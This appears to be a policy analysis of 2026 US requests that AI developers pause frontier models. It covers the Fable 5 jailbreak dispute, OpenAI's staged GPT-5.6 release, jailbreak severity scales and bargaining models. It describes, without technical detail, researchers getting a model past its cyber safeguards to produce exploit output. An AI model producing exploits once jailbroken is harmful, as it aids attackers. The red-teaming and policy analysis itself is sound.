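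Moussouris seems to have been right in predicting that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders. Her prediction that nobody could meaningfully fix it seems to have been wrong, if Anthropic's figure is accurate. Anthropic's decision to fix the jailbreak does not show that the jailbreak was dangerous, because the company had to satisfy the government to get its model back.

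By late June, some government agencies had determined that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Other models or failed safeguards?

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by whether it gives attackers anything that existing models do not. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, judged it by whether a barrier around a dangerous model had failed. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, Tom's Hardware reported. The same paper can therefore describe an output that is harmless by Anthropic's standard and a failure that is alarming by Sacks's.

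The comparison standard is useful because it measures the harm that a recall can prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, withdrawing Fable 5 deprives defenders of a tool but barely hinders the attacker.

The weakness of judging a model against a baseline is that the baseline keeps rising. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today it would not matter, because every scanner detects the flaw. This reasoning makes sense for one old vulnerability, but a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could pass every comparison while the overall danger grew.

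The baseline, GPT-5.5, may also be unsafe already. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. Matching GPT-5.5 therefore suggests that Fable 5 added little danger, but it doesn't show that the overall danger was small.

The safeguard standard fits how Anthropic had presented its models, since only safeguards separate Fable 5 from a model the company considered too dangerous for general release. When researchers get past those safeguards within two days, it is reasonable to suspect that there are other ways around them.

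Anthropic's own rules also weaken its case. In July, it published a list of the activities that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should allow or block. Anthropic classes fixing simple vulnerabilities as benign, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk. But it classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation, with no exception for exploits that other models could write. Fable 5 therefore seems to have produced at least one output that its safeguards should have stopped. Anthropic could reply that a simple demonstration is not a usable exploit.

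Every model eventually fails the safeguard standard. Anthropic warned that applying it across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level and so did not threaten national security. This partly answers the objection by limiting the standard to the most capable models. But if officials demanded perfect safeguards for those models, no developer could release one to the public.

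The government did not apply the standard that strictly. According to CNAS, Anthropic had disclosed in Fable 5's model card, the technical document published with a model, that the UK institute had jailbroken the model for single exchanges within hours. The institute extended the jailbreak to longer tasks within days. If any failed safeguard justified a recall, these jailbreaks were a better reason for one than Amazon's paper. Officials also let Fable 5 return on 1 July although its safeguards were still imperfect.

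A better test, combining the two standards, is whether the failed safeguard let users do something dangerous that they could not do elsewhere. The public evidence suggests that it did not for the tasks in Amazon's paper, but on 12 June nobody outside the government and the companies could tell whether it did for harder tasks. A brief pause to try the technique on harder code would have addressed that uncertainty, and it would have had a natural end when the testing finished.

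### Scoring the jailbreak

Along with its list of blocked activities, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
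- **Breadth** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. For example, Anthropic gave a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a benign database attack taken from common tutorials, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

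The following table applies the four axes to the June jailbreak. The scores are only an illustration.

| Axis | A reading that favours Anthropic | A reading that officials could defend |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero. Weaker models matched everything in Amazon's paper. | Above zero. The technique might also work on harder code, which the published tests do not cover. |
| Breadth | Low. It unlocked one kind of task. | Medium or high. It worked on several flaws and might work on any code that a user supplies. |
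| Ease of weaponization | Medium. The researchers needed several manual steps after getting the model's answers. | High. The wording required no special skill with AI models. |
| Discoverability | Low. On 12 June, the paper was still confidential. | High. Several companies reportedly found the technique within days of the launch. |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other three axes do not matter. If officials can justify even a low score above zero for capability gain, the other axes count too. The technique's simplicity would then count against Anthropic because it raises the scores for ease and discoverability, although the company and Moussouris had both treated it as a sign that the jailbreak was harmless. Moussouris's claim that nobody could fix the behaviour would also help the officials, because the draft lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason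 to raise the level.

Under this scale, much of the dispute therefore depends on one measurement, and it matters who makes it. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models across the industry. Testing variants would fill the main gap in Anthropic's published comparison.

CNAS also proposed four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Mythos was most dangerous in those long tasks. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on depth because it involved manual work.

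The two proposals also differ on what should follow from a score. Anthropic's covers how developers should respond but sets no level at which a government should ask for a pause. CNAS wanted the government's response to increase with the risk, from having the developer patch the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

In early July, Anthropic's scale was still a draft open to criticism. Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, but did not name OpenAI among them. It planned to use the scale to help decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. The government had given feedback, but that did not commit officials to using the scale before they next asked a developer to withdraw a model.

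## What happened when developers agreed to wait?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, 13 days after a launch that it had limited to a small group at the government's request. No order followed. Data-protection regulators had obtained similar pauses before. Meta delayed AI training in Europe for eleven months, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea for ten weeks. Since July, American developers have limited several powerful models, but press reports describe those limits as the companies' own decisions.

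### What the White House asked for

The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. They wanted the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

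A source told Axios that officials were treating other models of Mythos's calibre in the same way. OpenAI's own tests gave some support to the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. It did not combine them into a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that it fell short of "Critical", a cyber capability threshold in the company's safety rules.

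The request was expected. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, Axios' source said, and officials had already previewed the model's abilities.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick then discussed the model with Altman on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a more forceful account from The Information, a technology news site. In that account, OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials when Lutnick called and warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies.

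If that is right, agreeing with two White House offices on a staged release did not satisfy the Commerce Department. Neither account says that Lutnick threatened export controls. But he had imposed them on Anthropic only 12 days earlier, so Altman knew the department could use them.

### Who chose the customers?

OpenAI launched the limited preview on Friday 26 June. The chosen partners could use the models through OpenAI's interface for software developers and its coding tool, Codex, but ChatGPT users had to wait. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners and that the model was also available through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. OpenAI did not name the partners, and The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* noted that the company had not published the terms of the arrangement.

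It is therefore hard to tell how much control officials had over the list. Altman's "customer by customer" remark to his staff implies that officials decided. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it merely notified officials. In July a White House official went further, telling Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

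The White House official was right about the law, at least in that no order bound OpenAI, but Altman's description is probably closer to what happened in practice. He repeated the complaint on X, writing that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. He had a motive to blame Washington for an unpopular delay, so a better test is whether OpenAI ever added a partner against officials' wishes. Nobody has reported that it did.

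### OpenAI's reasons and its objection

OpenAI explained its agreement by calling the limited preview a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also hoped to use the time to help the administration develop the framework under Executive Order 14409 and a repeatable process for later models. A source told Gold that OpenAI had agreed during a "strange moment" when new models had no real federal rules. OpenAI did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

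In the same statement, the company objected to the arrangement, saying that government access of this kind should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. The defenders matter most to this argument because officials limited GPT-5.6 over its cyber capabilities. OpenAI claimed that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, each week of delay set back defenders more than attackers, but the claim is OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

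OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for going slowly. It acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Because of that uncertainty and the jump in capabilities, it paired stronger safeguards with a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have staged the release to some extent even without a request.

### How long was the delay?

During the preview, CAISI tested the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, a source told Axios. On Tuesday 7 July, the source said the administration had approved a broad launch. The White House denied that any such permission existed. Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch on Thursday, and it immediately began expanding the preview globally, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the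 public*. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* confirms the public release on 9 July.

The limited preview lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July, less than half of the 30 days that the executive order allows for government access. Altman had told his staff he hoped for a broad release a "couple of weeks later", and the pause ended at about that time.

Thirteen days is only an estimate of the delay the government caused, because OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have released the model. The true delay would be shorter if OpenAI had planned a short preview anyway, and longer if the talks with officials had already pushed the launch back before 26 June.

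The effect on safety is even less certain. Before the preview, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 GPU hours (a measure of computing time) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and outside experts had tried to break the safeguards by hand. The request gave officials time with the model before the public had it, but neither OpenAI nor CAISI has published what the government's tests added or said whether OpenAI changed anything because of them.

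### Requests about Mythos customers

Anthropic had accepted smaller limits on Mythos earlier in the year. According to Herrera and Nolan, it consulted US security agencies when it first extended Project Glasswing beyond the launch partners. Foreign governments and businesses then pressed for access to fix their own software.

Anthropic proposed the 111 further organisations and officials approved them, so this was not quite a voluntary pause request. But it accustomed both sides to the government having a say in who received the model. When Anthropic later added about 50 more, it informed officials of its decision, although they had come to expect a proposal.

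The only clear request concerned the telecommunications company, and Anthropic lost one customer by complying. Complying did little to repair its relationship with officials, who still considered export controls on Mythos over the same dispute.

By 26 June, when the Commerce Department partly restored Mythos 5, both companies were serving lists of approved organisations. OpenAI could legally have added a customer without permission, whereas Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign organisation not on the list.

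### Meta, X and DeepSeek

Data-protection regulators had been asking AI companies to wait since at least 2024. Their cases concern the personal data used to train or run a model, not what the model can do. The regulators also had clear legal powers they could use if a company refused.

Starting on 26 June 2024, Meta planned to train its AI models on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, acting on behalf of regulators across Europe, asked it to delay. The commission supervises Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. Meta announced on 14 June that it would pause. It said it was disappointed, had been informing regulators of its plans since March, and could not launch its AI assistant in Europe without the data.

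The pause lasted much longer than OpenAI's because the regulators first had to settle a legal question. The commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, when a company may train AI on personal data without consent. The board answered in December 2024. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and the commission said on 21 May that the company had made several improvements, including clearer notices and an easier form for users to object to the use of their posts. Training began on 27 May 2025, eleven months after the original date.

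X, the social network, agreed to pause only after the same regulator went to court. X had started using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, its AI chatbot, on 7 May 2024. The commission reportedly asked it to stop and then, in early August, applied to the Irish High Court for an order. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made that undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the court case ended. An undertaking given to a court is binding, so X's promise was voluntary only in that X made it before a judge could impose an order.

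DeepSeek's app faced both a voluntary pause request and a compulsory order within about two weeks in early 2025. Italy's data-protection authority asked the company on 28 January how it used people's data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

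South Korea's regulator instead recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed its privacy practices. DeepSeek accepted, and stopped new downloads on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data without their consent to companies in China and the United States. DeepSeek made changes, and downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

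It is hard to tell from the two DeepSeek cases whether asking works better than ordering, even though the product and the month were nearly the same, because DeepSeek behaved differently before either regulator decided what to do. It denied the Italian authority's jurisdiction, but admitted to the Korean one that it had paid too little attention to local law. A regulator has little reason to recommend rather than order when a company has just said the law doesn't apply to it.

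### The American review process after July

OpenAI had said it was accepting a temporary arrangement while the government built a permanent one. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework under Executive Order 14409 had been ready by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the framework to companies the next day and said they would not publish it.

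Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who attended those meetings. They told Axios that:

- the framework covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the underlying files) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition;
- it excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out;
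- during the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them;
- officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, because an early version may lack the final safeguards. It also means any problem the testers find is likely to delay a launch.

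The framework did not give developers the predictability they had asked for. In the week of the meetings, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. According to Axios, officials would not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies were working largely from memory. Semafor (2026) reported industry concern that firms outside the meetings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

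A source told Axios that Trump's AI framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Chinese developers don't want the US government's favor. The framework also leaves out open models, so it would not slow the release of a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, however capable it was.

The framework remained secret into the autumn. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

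CAISI, which had tested GPT-5.6, meanwhile grew weaker. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If officials ask for another pause, outsiders will find it harder to learn whether the technical evidence supports the request.

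The administration added a second voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compared it to the pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023, but noted that this time the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work. The signatories later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, and the reports on them mention no duty to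 delay a model when officials ask.

Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary review. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This exception would protect them from an indefinite pause, which no published text on the voluntary process rules out.

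The bill was still in committee in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month and that incoming committee chairs have promised more oversight of AI companies. The new Congress could press the administration to disclose the framework or any requests made under it.

### Did officials ask for limits on later models?

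OpenAI slowed development of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, under its own safety rules. It said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and the rules therefore required slower development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release, which implies that OpenAI made the decision before telling the government.

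The administration reviewed Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." His "of course" suggests that a leading developer no longer saw skipping the review as a serious option. The article does not cover how long the review took or whether officials asked for changes.

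OpenAI later decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes this decision, too, as the company's own choice.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP report in Arab News, says that Google was voluntarily giving the government early access and mentions no request to limit the model. However, Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet* says that Google will release Argon more widely only after it finishes testing with US agencies and a small pool of partners.

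Google plans to start with a small group, allow government testing, and release publicly afterwards. Officials had to ask OpenAI for a similar arrangement in June. They may have made unreported private requests about Argon or Astra, or they may have had little need to because developers now schedule time for government testing themselves. A count of public requests would then understate the government's influence over when models come out.

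### How the cases compare

Each pause with a known end lasted until the company or the regulator finished a particular task. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in under two weeks, DeepSeek changed its privacy practices in ten weeks, and Meta waited most of a year while regulators worked out what the law required. The sample is small and leaves out requests that companies accepted quietly. The table also includes Fable 5 and Italy's order against DeepSeek for contrast.

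| Case | Request | Legal threat or order | Response | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Delay AI training on Europeans' public posts | No order, but the regulator could have issued one | Agreed and objected publicly | 11 months from the planned start | Training began on 27 May 2025 with better notices and an easier way to object |
| X, 2024 | Reportedly, stop training Grok on Europeans' posts | Application to the Irish High Court | Gave a binding undertaking once the case was in court | Permanent for posts collected from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | The case ended on 4 September 2024 |
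| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Explain how it used personal data (no pause request) | Binding order on 30 January | Denied that European law applied | Open-ended | The regulator barred it from processing Italian users' data |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Suspend the app while fixing its privacy practices | No order | Stopped new downloads | 72 days | Downloads resumed on 28 April 2025 |
| Mythos, 2026 | Cut off one telecommunications company | Threat of export controls, according to the White House; Anthropic's side denies it | Complied quickly | Not reported | Officials still considered export controls |
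| Fable 5, 2026 | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Export controls on 12 June | Kept the model online until the order | Under three weeks offline | Returned on 1 July with a new classifier |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Limit the launch to government-approved partners | None reported | Agreed, but opposed it as a lasting default | 13 days | Public release on 9 July |

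## Why do developers refuse, and when do they agree?

Anthropic kept Fable 5 online on 12 June because it considered the jailbreak too minor to justify a recall. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later because it saw agreement as the quickest way to a public launch. Each company had to weigh the consequences of pausing against those of refusing, and by the time OpenAI chose, the export controls on Anthropic had made refusal look more damaging. Developers may also refuse for reasons that are hard to quantify, such as doubts about the evidence or about the officials making the request.

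### Anthropic's public objections

Anthropic's first complaint was about the evidence. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, describe three calls that Friday in which Amodei defended the safeguards to about half a dozen senior officials. According to another copy of their Politico story, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he also asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model.

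The officials replied that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and had "proof". Amazon had also told Anthropic about the jailbreak directly. This answers the complaint about the jailbreak itself, but not about anything the NSA had added, which Anthropic could not examine. Asking for time was also harder to justify once the model was public, because people could use the jailbreak during the talks. Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 for a day or two in return for a full briefing, but the press accounts of the calls mention no such offer from either side.

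Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get from rival models, and its later tests supported this for the tasks in Amazon's paper. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". Officials replied that no rival had reached Mythos's level. One told Axios that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. The request to OpenAI two weeks later made that assurance somewhat more credible.

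A developer that expects to release many models also has to consider the precedent. If Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak it considered minor, officials could ask for the same whenever researchers got past another model's safeguards, which they always do eventually. One person told Axios that the export controls amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Officials again replied that they were concerned only with models at Mythos's level or above. That exempts most models, but not the ones developers most want to sell. OpenAI resisted the precedent without refusing the pause, by saying publicly that such a process should not become the default, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

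Anthropic's last public objection was the harm to customers. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Officials could defend the order by saying that it barred only foreign nationals, and that Anthropic shut out everyone else because it could not tell its users apart. That would not justify the earlier request, which by Anthropic's account was to take the models down altogether. A better answer is that hospitals have more to fear from a cyberattack than from losing a new model for a few weeks, but this depends on whether the jailbreak made an attack more likely, which was the point in dispute.

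### Time, competitors and trust

Anthropic had reasons to refuse that its statement of 12 June did not mention. The requested pause had no end date, the company might lose ground to competitors, and it distrusted the administration.

Officials set a deadline for taking the models down, but the accounts of the calls include no date for restoring them. Sacks replied for the administration that weekend, writing that the issue "should be easily resolved" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". By his account, Anthropic could end the pause itself by repairing the model, but officials did not agree on what counted as a repair, which made this less reassuring. OpenAI knew much more clearly what it was accepting, since Altman expected a broad release within a couple of weeks.

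A pause also gives competitors time to catch up. Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an existential threat to Anthropic while OpenAI, SpaceX and Google were competing so aggressively. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. Officials can reduce this disadvantage by asking every comparable American developer to wait, as they began to do with GPT-5.6, but they have no such influence over Chinese developers. An order also gives competitors time to catch up, so fear of them is a good reason to refuse only if an order is unlikely or would be short.

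The distrust went back to a dispute over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation no American business had received before. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Sacks had also accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that suited it.

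Given that history, Anthropic could easily see a request to withdraw its best product as retaliation. Nolan reports that even Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

Officials also had complaints. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the export controls, and that the administration's dealings with the company had created a lack of trust. Officials in the departments involved felt that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages". These tensions probably made Anthropic quicker to suspect a political motive and officials quicker to interpret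 a technical argument as defiance, though they had no bearing on how dangerous the jailbreak was.

### When is refusing cheaper?

Suppose a developer cares only about its own costs and expects that agreeing will end the matter. It should refuse when:

**cost of pausing > probability of an order × cost of an order**

In an invented example, a developer loses 14 units from a pause and 28 from an order. If it thinks an order is 20% likely if it refuses, its expected loss from refusing is 5.6 units, so it refuses. At 75%, the expected loss is 21 units, so it agrees. The two choices have equal expected losses at 50%, so the developer refuses whenever it puts the chance below that.

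The break-even point moves a long way if the assumptions change. The figures below are invented too.

| Assumption | Expected cost of agreeing | Cost of an order | Developer agrees if the chance of an order is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 14 | 28 | 50% |
| An order would also bring lasting commitments on later models | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| Agreeing leaves a 10% chance of an order anyway | 16.8 | 28 | 60% |
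| At one unit a day, the pause is equally likely to last 14 or 60 days | 37 | 28 | Never |

The last row shows why an end date matters. With no limit on the pause, the developer in this example would refuse even if it were certain to receive an order. If officials promised to end the pause after 14 days, it would agree whenever it thought an order was more than 50% likely, as in the original example.

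Anthropic's experience with the telecommunications company resembles the row about the chance of an order that remains after a developer agrees. Some officials kept considering export controls even after Anthropic had cut the customer off. A company that gets no credit for agreeing has less reason to agree to the next request.

### How the Fable 5 order changed the odds

Before June, the US government had never used export controls to take a widely used AI model off the market, so a developer could reasonably have thought an order unlikely. How much one case should change that view depends on how confident the developer was beforehand.

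Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer had put the chance of an order after refusal at 20%. If it gives that guess the same weight as one real case, the Fable 5 order raises its estimate to 60%, the average of 20% and 100%. Its expected loss from refusing is then 16.8 units, so it agrees to a pause that would lose it 14. If it gives its guess the weight of four real cases, the estimate rises only to 36% and it still refuses.

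There are good reasons to give the Fable 5 order a lot of weight. The Commerce Department acted within hours and against a company worth almost a trillion dollars. The person who spoke to Axios about licensing took it to mean that "Companies will not screw with the White House." Lawyers at HSF Kramer concluded that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary review. On the other hand, a developer on better terms with the administration might think Anthropic was a special case, or might expect a court to block the next order.

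The June case also gave developers a better idea of how an order would affect them. Anthropic had its models back in under three weeks, sooner than many would have feared, but it was left with commitments that affect later releases. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic had since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply. If a developer can identify foreign users, it can keep serving Americans under a similar order. That would make an order less disruptive for the developer, but officials might then be more willing to issue one.

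OpenAI's agreement fits the prediction that the order would make refusal less attractive, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI was already discussing its release with officials before the Fable 5 shutdown and might have agreed anyway.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out any harm that a pause would prevent. A developer that cares about that harm should subtract it from the cost of pausing. In the original example, a developer that expects the pause to prevent 10 units of harm faces a net cost of 4, so it should agree if it thinks an order is more than about 14% likely. Officials can therefore win agreement by showing that the danger is real, as well as by making an order more likely. If Anthropic really believed that the jailbreak added no danger, it had no prevented harm to subtract from its cost of pausing.

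Concern for its reputation can lead a developer to refuse or to agree. A company that withdraws a model admits that its safety claims may have been wrong, but one known for AI safety looks bad if it appears to dismiss a warning. A policy expert told Fox Business that the administration will take a tough stance when a company leads the conversation on safety and then seems reluctant to address a concern.

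A developer may also refuse on principle. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company with this view might refuse an informal request even when agreeing would be less damaging to it. The same company might obey a more damaging order, as Anthropic did, because it accepts that it has to follow the law. Anthropic also did not challenge the order in court. HSF Kramer suggested that negotiating may get a company a faster and better result than suing.

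### Agreements made under threat

Economists have studied similar bargains over pollution, where a firm agrees to clean up because it expects the legislature to force it to if it refuses. Much of this work builds on Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In a 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, they found that a regulator and a single firm can always reach an agreement that benefits both. The firm generally cleans up more when legislation is more likely. If the threat is strong enough, the agreement can produce the best outcome for society, though it may not.

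Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, explain why a deal is always possible in a model of this kind. The firm will accept any target that costs no more than it expects to pay if the talks fail, allowing for the chance that no law passes. The regulator will accept any target that does at least as much good as it expects from trying to legislate, minus the cost of the attempt. The strictest target the firm will accept is stricter than the weakest one the regulator will accept, because both sides prefer a certain, moderate target to a gamble and the regulator saves the effort of getting a law passed.

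The same reasoning can apply to the length of a pause. Suppose the developer loses the same amount each day its model is offline, and an order would keep the model offline for 28 days. If an order is 75% likely, the developer will agree to a pause of up to 21 days (0.75 × 28). Officials also value each day offline equally, but would give up six days to avoid the legal work and bad publicity of an order, so they will accept any pause of at least 15 days (21 − 6). If an order is only 25% likely, both sides will accept a pause of 1 to 7 days.

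The credibility of the threat sets the range of possible settlements, and bargaining power determines where in that range the two sides settle. A developer whose model the government badly needs can hold out for terms near the minimum. One that is about to sell shares and wants the dispute to end quickly may have to accept terms near the maximum.

Anthropic was in a weaker position after 12 June because the government had already carried out its threat. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. OpenAI negotiated before the government issued any order, and its known concessions were a short delay and giving the government some say over its first customers.

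Firms can also make the government less likely to carry out its threat. In Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), that likelihood depends on lobbying. An AI developer can lobby too, or persuade officials that a court would strike down an order. If an order then seems less likely, the developer can negotiate a shorter pause.

Whether firms agree also depends on how many of them the regulator threatens. When it threatens a whole industry, each firm hopes the others will do enough to satisfy the regulator. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding makes an agreement less likely, although Dawson and Segerson (2000) found in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that some firms still have an incentive to take part. When officials threaten one named company, as they did on 12 June, it can't free-ride, but it would have to pause while its competitors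 carry on, which gives it another reason to refuse.

Some of the scholars reviewed in Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018) argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, found that a stronger threat can backfire. In their model, an industry can clean up early to deter an environmental group from campaigning for a law that would require a cleanup of ½. If campaigning costs the group k and the law would pass with probability λ, the industry has to clean up by at least ½ − k/λ to deter the campaign. The industry's cost is the square of the amount it cleans up.

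For example, let k be 0.05:

- If the law has a 15% chance of passing, a cleanup of about 0.17 is enough, and the industry does it because it is cheap.
- At 50%, the industry would have to clean up by 0.40. It does nothing and takes its chances with the law.
- At 95%, it would have to clean up by about 0.45. It does so, because the law is almost certain otherwise.

The industry stops cooperating in the middle case because the amount it must do has grown faster than the danger of doing nothing. The same may happen with pause requests: if officials make an order more likely but also ask for a full withdrawal where they would once have accepted a short delay, a developer that would have agreed may refuse.

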